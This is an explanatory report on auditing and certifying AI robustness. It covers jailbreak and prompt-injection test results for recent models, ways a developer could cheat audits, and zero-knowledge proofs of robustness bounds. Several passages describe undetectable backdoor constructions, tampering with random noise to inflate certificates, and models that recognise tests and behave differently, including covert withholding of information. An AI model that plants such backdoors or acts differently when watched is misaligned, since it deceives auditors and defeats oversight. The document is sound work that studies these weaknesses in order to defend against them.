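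UK AISI credits the progress to extra layers of defence, including monitors that check conversations as they happen, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. But some very recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for topics other than biological misuse, even on the same model, and models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak. A certificate based on seven hours of resistance to biology questions should therefore claim robustness only on that topic.

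A relying party also cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. UK AISI measured how well different models resisted attacks from a public competition and compared the results with the models' scores on a standard capability benchmark. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

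Open-weight models are much harder to protect because anyone can download the weights, cheaply remove the trained-in refusals, and switch off any monitors. The developer can't repair copies it doesn't host. A test of the original model's safeguards is therefore of little use to anyone worried about deliberate misuse.

UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to Digital Watch, a configuration issue kept UK AISI from verifying that the final version worked. The test result therefore applies only to an earlier version, although the repaired one matters more to users.

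### Five results for one model

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates as Critical for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so a jailbreak of Astra could do more damage than one of an earlier model.

The table compares five tests of Astra's resistance to attack or misuse. The first result comes from OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* and the others from the system card. Gray Swan, which makes automated attack tools, tested prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

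| Attacker and test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks | Refused 91.5% | Refused 59% |
| SecureBio's harmful biology requests, with safeguards on | Refused 82.9% | Refused 66.2% |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 prompt injections, 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% attack success | 27.0% attack success |
| Jailbreak search by four private firms with grey-box access | None met OpenAI's severity criteria | |
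| OpenAI's own jailbreak search with privileged access | Found new jailbreaks and added mitigations | |

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three direct comparisons. It is much harder to say how robust Astra is in absolute terms.

The result from the four private firms is the hardest to use, although it sounds the most reassuring. OpenAI's published account of their work doesn't give the hours, number of attempts or budget. Without these, a relying party can't tell whether jailbreaking Astra takes a skilled team more than a month or more than an afternoon. There may also have been smaller jailbreaks that didn't meet the severity criteria.

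OpenAI's own team did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The team could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, neither of which is available through the public product. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, or about 23 years on a single chip, counting only the computation for Astra's side of the conversations.

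The two searches aren't perfectly comparable. They may have covered different versions of the safeguards, and the jailbreaks OpenAI found may not have met the criteria it set for the outside firms. Even so, the contrast supports Casper and colleagues' argument that deeper access leads to better attacks. OpenAI also says that its privileged access made jailbreaks easier to find.

### Why outside numbers differ from the developer's

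Gray Swan's result is especially useful because OpenAI ran its own tests for the same kind of attack. In OpenAI's tests, the share of queries in which Astra resisted hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. In Gray Swan's test, the failure rate fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

The gap may exist partly because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red for the internal tests. A model tends to do best against the attacker it was trained against. The two tests also used different scenarios and counted failures differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is a good reason to test models with attackers whose methods the developer hasn't trained on.

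OpenAI is aware of this problem and took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets from an attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data. It also warns that older models score badly on these sets partly because the prompts were designed to break them. Comparisons that use such prompts exaggerate the new model's advantage, because nobody has yet searched as hard for prompts that break the new model.

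Astra's results on biology requests depend heavily on who writes the list of test requests. In OpenAI's own evaluation, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones (with both legitimate and harmful uses), even without the extra filters. SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused only 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse.

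Some of this difference comes from grading. OpenAI accepts a partial answer if it is safe, while SecureBio counted a request as refused if it was fully blocked or if a jury of models judged the answer to be a refusal in substance. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also noted that the answers that got through could vary a lot in risk, so the share of requests that got dangerous help may be lower than the 17.1% that got an answer. OpenAI and an outside specialist can still disagree about roughly one request in six, so a certificate has to specify whose judgement it uses.

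### A standard test for comparing models

Each of these tests fits one developer's model and rules. A hospital choosing between chatbots would want the same test for all of them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is trying to provide a common test. *AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduced version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark, which MLCommons still listed as a draft in June 2026.

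The benchmark first measures how a system handles plain harmful requests from someone who isn't trying to trick it. For text-only systems, MLCommons uses 1,200 prompts across twelve risk categories. It then applies a range of attack techniques and grades the responses by the same rules. The main result is what MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safety under normal conditions − safety under attack

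The gap between a system's safety scores on plain requests and under attack measures how much the attacks achieved, but it can mislead someone who only wants the safer system. Suppose system A gives safe answers to 99% of plain requests and 90% under attack, while system B's scores are 80% and 75%. System B has the smaller gap, 5 points against 9, but under attack it gives harmful answers two and a half times as often as system A. A certificate should state the safety score under attack and use the gap only to help explain that score.

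None of the text systems in the published results earned the top safety grade, Excellent. Three were rated Very Good, meaning somewhat better than a reference system. MLCommons removed the systems' names, so the results describe the industry as a whole but can't help anyone choose a product.

The 1,200 baseline prompts come from a public demonstration set, so a developer could train on them and raise the baseline score without making the system much more robust to attack. Keeping the prompts hidden would prevent this for a while, but repeated use gradually exposes them.

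A more basic limitation of any fixed collection of attacks is that a real attacker can adapt. In October 2025, researchers from several laboratories showed that attacks adapted to each defence broke most of the published defences they examined, many of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. A standard benchmark is a fair way to compare resistance to known attacks, but a good score is weak evidence that a system will resist an attacker who studies it.

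### What the tests can support

A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness at least as bad as the one found. The time the attack took is only an upper limit on the least time needed to break the system. If an expert breaks it in 7 hours, somebody else might have done it in 2, so the test doesn't show that the system is "secure for 7 hours". A search that failed after 7 hours wouldn't show that either.

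UK AISI's two systems also show that an audit's verdict on the same system depends on the time allowed. If an auditor had given the same expert one hour for each system, the first would have failed after 10 minutes and the second would have passed. Both would have passed with a limit of five minutes and failed with a limit of two working days.

The testers' skill matters just as much. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the one on the second system. A team of novices given a full week might well have passed the system, even if they had reported many attempts to break it.

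The number of attempts can have the same effect as the number of hours. If attempts were independent, a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt would produce the 8.5% over 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's test of longer conversations plots results against the attacker's budget. For a budget of n attacks, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This curve is more informative than a single rate because a relying party can look up the result for the number of attempts it is worried about.

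### Should certificates measure effort?

A certificate that required a chatbot to have no jailbreaks would be useless today, because UK AISI's record suggests that no tested system would qualify. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model built with deep learning, and says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. A certificate that measured this effort would reflect what developers are trying to achieve, and could distinguish a system that can be jailbroken in 10 minutes from one that takes all day.

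Requiring more effort also keeps some people out, because many would-be attackers don't have a day to spare or the skill to use it well. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show repeated signs of misuse, so a slow attack gives it more chances to notice. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can delay easy, widespread misuse, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

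Burglary ratings for safes are a precedent. A TL-30 rating means a safe's door withstood 30 minutes of attack with a specified set of tools. Buyers understand that a burglar with more time or better tools could still get in.

A jailbreak is easier to copy than a burglary because it is text. Once somebody publishes it, everyone else can skip the hours it took to develop, whereas somebody who opens one TL-30 safe still has to do the physical work on the next one. The 10-minute result in UK AISI's first test shows how little time an attack can take after publication. An effort figure therefore measures the first attacker's effort, and it holds for later attackers only while the attack stays private or until the developer fixes the weakness.

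Automation is a bigger problem for certificates that count expert hours, because a program can search for jailbreaks while no expert is working. OpenAI reports that newer attackers such as GPT-Red find more jailbreaks with the same amount of computing. An attack that took a person 40 hours at the time of the audit might therefore take 20 minutes of a person's time and a modest computing bill six months later. The certificate would still record the audit accurately but would be a poor guide to the current risk.

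Defenders can automate too, and OpenAI's training with GPT-Red appears to have helped Astra. But this mostly benefits the next model or update. A certified version that stays unchanged faces attack tools that keep improving.

Measuring cost in money would fix part of this, since it can include computing as well as wages. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Prices are easier than hours to compare across human and automated attackers, but they go out of date as attacks get cheaper.

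Effort-based certificates seem worth having if they expire quickly. They should state the attacker's skill, access and hours, the automated tools used, and the computing budget. The auditor should rerun the test when much better attack tools appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

Rerunning only the old attacks would mostly measure how well the developer had patched them, though it would take less work. OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit their attacks so that it can reproduce and patch them. It found no material regressions when it tried historical jailbreaks on Astra. It also tried systematic variations of known attacks, and none produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, so the patches seem to cover more than the exact prompts it had received.

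## How can a developer pass an audit with a model that is not robust?

An auditor can rely on the results of queries or attacks only if the developer's server responds to the auditor as it would to any other user. A dishonest developer can break that assumption during or after the audit. It can also tamper with the calculation behind a robustness bound, or hide a weakness in the model before the audit. Results can be misleading even when the developer is honest, because language models sometimes behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

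### Recognising the auditor

The simplest cheat is to send the auditor's queries to a safer system. The developer of the hospital classifier could run every audited discharge summary through a spelling corrector and leave the corrector out of the product it sells. The developer only has to recognize the auditor's queries, which often come from a dedicated account. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that auditors usually have to notify a platform before they start. They also cite a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by Meta and independent scientists, which drew criticism because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the audit.

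A chatbot that gives safer answers to suspicious prompts is using a safeguard if it treats every user the same way. It becomes cheating when the answer depends on who is asking, so the auditor mainly needs to hide its identity.

An auditor can try to hide the test by sending the queries gradually from ordinary accounts, but the developer may ban accounts that keep sending jailbreaks, and an auditor with grey-box access can't be anonymous. As a compromise, the auditor can run the main test with special access and then repeat a random sample of it through ordinary accounts. If the public chatbot fails on 10% of the attack prompts and the audited one on none, 30 repeats have a 96% chance of exposing at least one failure. A developer that recognises the repeated prompts can still defeat this check, so the auditor should keep some prompts out of the main test and send them only through ordinary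 accounts.

### How much room a cheating developer has

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer that answers every audit query honestly but may replace the model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers on every input the auditor tried, because the auditor could send those inputs again. The auditor knows what type of model the developer uses, such as decision trees, and wants to limit how much the replacement could differ from the original.

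They measured demographic parity, which is the share of one group that gets a positive decision minus the share of another group that does. It runs from −1 to 1, so two models can differ by at most 2. If the developer's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the largest possible difference after the audit is:

2 − (share of group A that the auditor queried + share of group B that the auditor queried)

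An auditor who has queried 10% of each group therefore still allows a change of 1.8. The formula depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group, not on which ones. No query strategy can beat random sampling, because the auditor learns nothing about one person from an answer about another. Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for models that can match any answers on the audited inputs while staying accurate elsewhere, as many large models can.

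Godinot and colleagues audited 10% of each of three datasets of personal records. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left the developer very little room to manipulate the audit. With the most flexible models, that room came close to its maximum of 2 on two of the three datasets. For this reason, they want regulators to have more than black-box access.

The theorem is about fairness in yes-or-no classifiers. The problem looks worse for robustness, because a single bad input makes a claim of local robustness false. Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 of the roughly 450,000 one-character variants of a discharge summary. A fully flexible replacement model could give the same answers as the original on those 10,000 and get the other 440,000 or so wrong.

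Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider a developer that also lies during the audit. It sees all the queries at once and may change any answer to look fair. To detect this, the auditor uses a set of cases whose right answers it already knows. A developer that changes its answers this way will usually get more of these cases wrong, and the auditor can catch it if it makes too many errors.

The auditor has to keep its prior knowledge private. If the developer knows what the auditor would accept as plausible, it can pick answers that are both plausible and fair. Even when the auditor's knowledge was private, a developer could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups in experiments with employment records and celebrity photos. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases removed the hidden unfairness when the task was to tell whether somebody was smiling, but not in the other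 experiments reported. On a hard task, even an honest developer's model makes many mistakes, so a few extra ones are hard to detect.

This defence doesn't carry over well to robustness, because faking robustness means giving the auditor right answers, whereas faking fairness tends to introduce wrong ones. The hospital developer's hidden spelling corrector would return the correct codes, which would match the auditor's private labels. Checking against known answers is more useful for a chatbot, because a swapped-in system that refuses anything suspicious will probably also refuse harmless requests that the public version answers.

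### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish testing from real use and adapt its behaviour. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, calls this awareness verbalized if the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test, and unverbalized if only the model's internal signals indicate one. Developers have reported verbalized awareness in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, among others.

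In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to see whether its remarks about being tested affect its behaviour. Removing the remarks raised the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that the remarks influence behaviour rather than merely accompany it. An auditor with ordinary access couldn't run this experiment, because it requires editing the reasoning while the model is producing an answer.

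Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect test awareness either. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal signals, it found unverbalized awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for verbalized awareness. Using a newer method that describes internal signals in words, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned a test.

Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and internal signals, permission to retrain it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for steerable endpoints, interfaces that let an evaluator suppress the signals associated with being tested. Anthropic suppressed such signals in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw certain kinds of misbehaviour increase somewhat. Apollo Research argues that if a developer uses such a tool in its own tests,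 outside evaluators should have an equivalent.

The case is convincing for tests of deception, although Apollo Research has an interest in getting more access. It is less clear how much evaluation awareness distorts robustness audits, because none of these figures comes from a jailbreak test. When a prompt looks like a test, a model might refuse more often, making the measured attack success rate too low, or comply more often because a test seems harmless, making the rate too high.

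An auditor who uses steering has to trust that the interface, which the developer builds, suppresses the right signals and nothing else. The steered model also differs from the one users get, so a certificate should report results with and without steering. Apollo Research suggests isolated test environments to protect the model during such deep access, but leaves the technical details to later research.

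### Swapping the model after the audit

A developer can pass an audit with one model and then put a cheaper or weaker one behind the same interface. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several ways to do this. A provider can quantize the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory and computation. It can send a random share of requests to another model, or use the advertised model only for queries that look like benchmark questions. It can also return less information with each answer, which leaves the auditor less to analyse.

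Because a language model's answers vary at random, an auditor has to compare many of them statistically to detect a swapped model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the provider's model with the auditor's own reference copy. The auditor scores each of the provider's answers and ranks it among the scores of many answers from the reference copy to the same prompt. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks suggest a substitution. The prompts should look like ordinary traffic so that the provider can't pick them out and send them to the model it claims to be running.

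A difference in output doesn't prove cheating, because honest providers run the same model with different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. On real providers of two model families, the test met its standard for false alarms on all 26 plain honest services. It needed a few hundred requests to detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers. The requests cost cents, and the computation took a few minutes on a graphics card.

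That is practical to repeat every day, but both tests need a local copy of the model. Auditors can get one if the model is open-weight, but the developers of the hospital classifier and the chatbot won't hand theirs over. An auditor without the weights could save a large sample of answers during the audit and compare later answers with it. This would reveal many changes, but if the developer was already cheating during the audit, the saved sample would come from the wrong model.

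Rare substitutions are also much harder to catch. If a provider replaces one answer in a thousand at random, an auditor who sends 300 requests has only a 26% chance of reaching the substitute at least once. The provider can lower that chance further by choosing which requests to divert.

The changes that matter most for robustness may not affect ordinary answers. For example, if a developer switches off a chatbot's jailbreak filter, the chatbot still answers recipe questions the same way. The auditor can detect the change only by including attack prompts, which are the prompts a cheating developer can most easily recognise. Hardware attestation could tie each answer to the audited model without relying on statistics.

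### Rigging the noise

Randomized smoothing certifies a model by its answers to many noisy copies of an input, so the certificate is trustworthy only if the noise is. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that tampering with the random number generator can make the certified radius too large without changing the classifier.

The attack targets the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. The generator produces 64-bit numbers, which NumPy turns into bell-curve noise. One bit decides whether the noise is positive or negative, eight choose a slice of the bell curve, and the other 55 choose a position within the slice. Changing the sign bit on some draws makes the noise lopsided, so the copies differ from the original image more in one direction than the other. Changing the slice bits can push the noise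 towards zero, which keeps the copies closer to the original and makes them more likely to get the same answer.

Dahiya and colleagues tested this on 500 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table shows results for images whose predicted class stayed the same. The p-value comes from a standard test of whether 5,000 noise samples follow a bell curve, and a value below 0.01 would be flagged.

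| Change to the noise | Radius inflated more than 1.5 times | Largest inflation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it positive | 28% of images | 81 times | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Some negative noise made positive | 9% | 18 times | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Some noise moved towards zero | 7% | 6 times | 0.045 |

An 81-fold inflation is possible only if the honest radius was below 0.01, because the largest radius anyone can certify with these settings is about 0.80. Smaller inflations of larger radii may matter more in practice. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier results on ImageNet, where the chance of finding an adversarial input was 17% within 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% within twice that radius.

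The mildest change in the table passes the bell-curve test. The tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, can catch it, but only with enough data. Three of them detected every version of the attack when given a million bits at a time. For the two versions that were hardest to detect, the pass rate dropped significantly only above 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for those three tests is 100 bits, so an auditor who follows it could easily miss the attack.

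Auditors who draw their own noise avoid most of this, but the developer still controls the server. Dahiya and colleagues warn that the developer could use a denoising model to remove the auditor's noise, then add its own. This is another form of query recognition, and it is easy because an image covered in random noise looks nothing like ordinary traffic. The smoothed model also needs fresh noise for every user after the audit, and that noise normally comes from the developer's own generator. Checking the generator continuously would be impractical because the NIST tests take hours.

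### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A developer can pass an audit by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the model's answer. The developer can submit the exact weights it will deploy and still change the model's answers later, so it doesn't need to recognise the auditor or swap the model after the audit.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier and finds it accurate. The company then sells customers instructions for changing a few minor details in their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors can be undetectable in two senses.

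The black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a routine to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier works as before. To activate the backdoor, the company signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the other part.

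An auditor without the secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing many such inputs doesn't help the auditor make a new one. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

The 40-bit trigger discussed earlier was hard to guess, but anyone who found it in the code could use it. In this construction, the code contains only the public key, so reading the code doesn't reveal a working trigger. It may, however, reveal a signature checker, which a loan classifier doesn't need. The construction therefore guarantees undetectability only against auditors who can query the model but can't read its code.

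The white-box construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to much simpler models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features. For an input x, each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where the method draws the weights g from a bell curve and b is a random shift. Training then fits only the final layer, which adds up the units' outputs with different weights and takes the sign of the total as the answer.

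A dishonest developer runs this method faithfully on the agreed data and tampers only with the random draws. The developer picks weights g that look like ordinary bell-curve noise but contain a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each unit and therefore of their total, so the classifier changes its answer.

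Telling these weights from honestly generated ones would require solving certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. A second version, for one-layer networks with a common type of unit called ReLU, relies on how hard it is to find a hidden pattern in random data.

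These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature-based one because the developer adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors would survive the further training that most networks get after their random start, so their white-box proof doesn't cover the large language models in use today.

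*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a large class of deep networks. The backdoored models are statistically so close to honestly trained ones that even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. But the result doesn't directly undermine a robustness bound. Local robustness fails when similar inputs get different answers, whereas this backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs.

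### Does this make certification impossible?

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose an ideal training method produces a perfectly robust classifier, and a dishonest developer can make a backdoored one that looks the same but has an adversarial input close to every input. Suppose also that there is a fast verifier that reads a model and certifies it only if it is robust.

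1. The verifier is useful, so it certifies the honest classifier with, for example, 90% probability.
2. The verifier is sound, so it certifies the backdoored classifier with negligible probability.
3. Running the verifier on an unknown classifier would therefore usually reveal which of the two it is.
4. By assumption, no fast method can do that, so the verifier can't exist.

Any fast verifier must therefore either certify some backdoored models or refuse to certify the honest one. A better audit technique couldn't overcome this limit, though an impractical amount of computing power could.

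The argument is valid, but it assumes that the training method allows an undetectable backdoor. Conversely, if a fast and sound verifier can certify a method's models, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor of this kind in them. The Lipschitz-type bound of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, computed from the weights, is one such verifier. If a backdoor lets a single edit change a classifier's answer on some text, the bound can't certify that text at one edit, whatever the developer did during training.

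With some exceptions, robustness bounds are therefore available only for models built to be certifiable. One exception is a claim small enough to check in full. A discharge summary has fewer than 2^19 (about 524,000) one-character variants, so the choice of variant can encode fewer than 19 bits, while a secure signature takes hundreds. An auditor who tries every variant will find any backdoor that a single edit can activate, provided the server answers honestly.

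Smoothing is another exception, because the smoothed model is robust within the certified radius even if the original classifier has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar remedy but warn that a developer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that is triggered by a larger change to the input. The certificate would still be true, but it wouldn't cover that backdoor.

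*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also argues that bounds in general rule out backdoors activated by small changes to the input, but not those activated by a real object in a photograph or by the topic of a text. A certificate of local robustness therefore shouldn't state that a model has no backdoors.

For some tasks, a user can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this using known structure in the correct answers. For example, if the right answer is a linear function of the input, a user can add a random value r to the input x, query the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. This method needs only black-box access, but medical coding has no comparably simple structure to exploit.

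*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants by poisoning training data, where the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. The attack works only if training learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples could learn it by the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but was impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

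This is of limited help in an audit because the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor in use won't have any. Besides changing labels, a dishonest developer can choose the random starting values or edit the weights directly, and Kaneko's result explicitly excludes both.

The most direct remedy is to check how the developer trained the model. A proof that the developer ran the right algorithm on the right data isn't enough, because the white-box construction needs only rigged random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, that the developer prove it drew them honestly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Checking the training this way requires an agreed training method and much more computing than ordinary training. They leave open what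 to do when the customer is paying partly for the developer's expertise in choosing the method.

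## How can a developer prove robustness without showing the weights?

A robustness bound depends only on the finished weights, so a developer that can prove one doesn't have to prove anything about how it trained the model. It also can't cheat by recognising the auditor's queries, because the auditor doesn't send any. Computing the bound requires the weights, but the developer can keep them secret by doing the computation itself and using a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did it correctly.

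### Proving a claim about hidden data

A standard illustration involves a colour-blind person with a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them. A friend wants to prove that the colours differ without revealing which ball is red. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether there was a swap. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

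Here the friend is the prover and the colour-blind person is the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof concerns a public statement and a secret that makes it true. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, list the properties such a proof must have:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, even a prover who breaks the protocol can't get the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability.
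- Zero knowledge: even a verifier who breaks the protocol learns nothing about the secret except that the statement is true.

In a robustness proof, the developer is the prover and the weights are the secret. The verifier can be the auditor, or the relying party if the developer publishes the proof. The public statement contains an input, a distance, the model's answer and a commitment to the weights. The commitment is necessary because some robust network always exists, such as one that gives the same answer to every input. The developer has to show that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy the robustness claim.

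A verifier can check a long calculation with a random test instead of repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that a matrix D is the product of B and C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares D × r with B × (C × r), which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If even one entry of D is wrong, the two results agree only by coincidence. When the numbers in r are drawn from about 10⁷⁶ possible values, the chance of that is about one in 10⁷⁶. Real systems use a more elaborate version in which the developer first commits to B, C and D, so the verifier can run the test without seeing them.

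### The calculation to be proved

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving robustness bounds this way. PANDA uses CROWN, a method of computing bounds that many current verification tools are based on.

CROWN works on networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, then passes every sum through an activation function, such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. The activation functions make the worst case hard to find. With weighted sums alone, an attacker would only need to push each input number to one end of its permitted range. CROWN therefore encloses each activation function between two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it, over the range of values that the neuron can receive.

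Consider a network with one input x, one neuron and this margin between the chosen class and its rival:

margin = 0.2 − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The developer claims that the answer stays the same for every x within 0.1 of 0.5.

1. Write z for x − 0.5. Then z lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. Over this range, ReLU(z) starts at 0 and ends at 0.1. The line through these two end points is 0.5z + 0.05. ReLU never rises above it, because its graph only bends upwards.
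3. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 − (0.5z + 0.05), which equals 0.15 − 0.5z.
4. This is lowest at z = 0.1, where it equals 0.1. The bound is above zero, so CROWN certifies the point.

The bound is exact here, since the true margin at x = 0.6 is also 0.1. In other cases it is too low. Suppose the margin is 0.03 + ReLU(z) − 0.5z over the same range. It never falls below 0.03, so the network is robust. Here a higher ReLU value raises the margin, so CROWN needs the line below the curve, and the basic version offers only the lines 0 and z. Both give a worst case of −0.02, so the result is "unknown". A newer variant, α-CROWN, allows any slope from 0 to 1, and a slope of 0.5 proves robustness in this example, though no choice of lines works for every network.

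With more layers, CROWN bounds the neurons of the first layer, uses the lines that replace their activation functions to bound the second, and so on. For each layer, it works backwards to the input, replacing activation functions with lines and multiplying by the weights of the layer before, until it has a pair of bounds in terms of the input.

This is more precise than passing ranges forward. Suppose one neuron computes x + 1, another computes x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the expressions gives exactly 1, while the ranges alone allow any difference from 0.8 to 1.2.

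Multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one. CROWN therefore splits each coefficient matrix into its positive and negative parts. For an upper bound, it uses the upper lines with the positive part and the lower lines with the negative part.

### How PANDA proves it

CROWN has to search for good lines, and doing that search inside a zero-knowledge proof would waste a lot of time. Checking that a line stays above a curve is much easier than finding the best such line. In PANDA, the developer therefore searches outside the proof and proves only that the results are valid.

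1. The developer and the verifier agree on the input, the distance ε, the network's architecture and the exact claim. The distance is the largest change to any single input number. The basic claim compares the chosen class with one rival, so a full certificate has to cover every rival class.
2. The developer converts its weights to whole numbers, because zero-knowledge proofs generally can't handle decimals, and commits to them.
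3. The developer runs CROWN outside the proof and commits to every intermediate result, including the lines and the bounds on each neuron.
4. For each matrix calculation, the developer proves that the committed result follows from the committed inputs.
5. For each split into positive and negative parts, the developer uses a table lookup. It proves that pairs such as (−3, 0) and (2, 2) appear in a public table of ReLU values, without showing which rows it used.
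6. For each neuron, the developer proves that the two lines enclose the activation function over the neuron's whole range.
7. The developer proves that the final worst-case margin isn't negative. This is also a lookup, in a table that contains only the permitted values.

The developer also has to prove that it rounded correctly. Suppose it stores 0.327 as 327, in thousandths, and wants to convert it to hundredths. Rounding down gives 32. The developer proves that 100 × 327 = 1,000 × 32 + 700 and that the remainder, 700, is between 0 and 999. Only 32 leaves a remainder in that range, so the developer can't choose a more convenient whole number.

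### Checking a curve at a few points

Proving that a line encloses the activation function looks difficult, because a neuron's range contains infinitely many values. However many of them are checked, the line could still cross the function between two checked values.

A line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends of the range stays on or above it in between, so checking the two ends is enough. In the one-neuron example, 0.5z + 0.05 equals 0 at z = −0.1 and 0.1 at z = 0.1, which matches ReLU at both ends. The lower line is a × z, where a is 0 or 1. The developer proves that a × (a − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, so the verifier learns that the line is valid but not whether a is 0 or 1.

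Keeping that choice secret matters because it depends on the neuron's range, which CROWN computes from the secret weights. The same equations work for neurons that are always on or always off, so the proof doesn't reveal which neurons those are.

S-shaped activation functions such as tanh need more work. The gap between a line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the range or at a point where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, one on each side of zero. So it is enough to check the gap at four points, the two ends of the range and the two equal-slope points.

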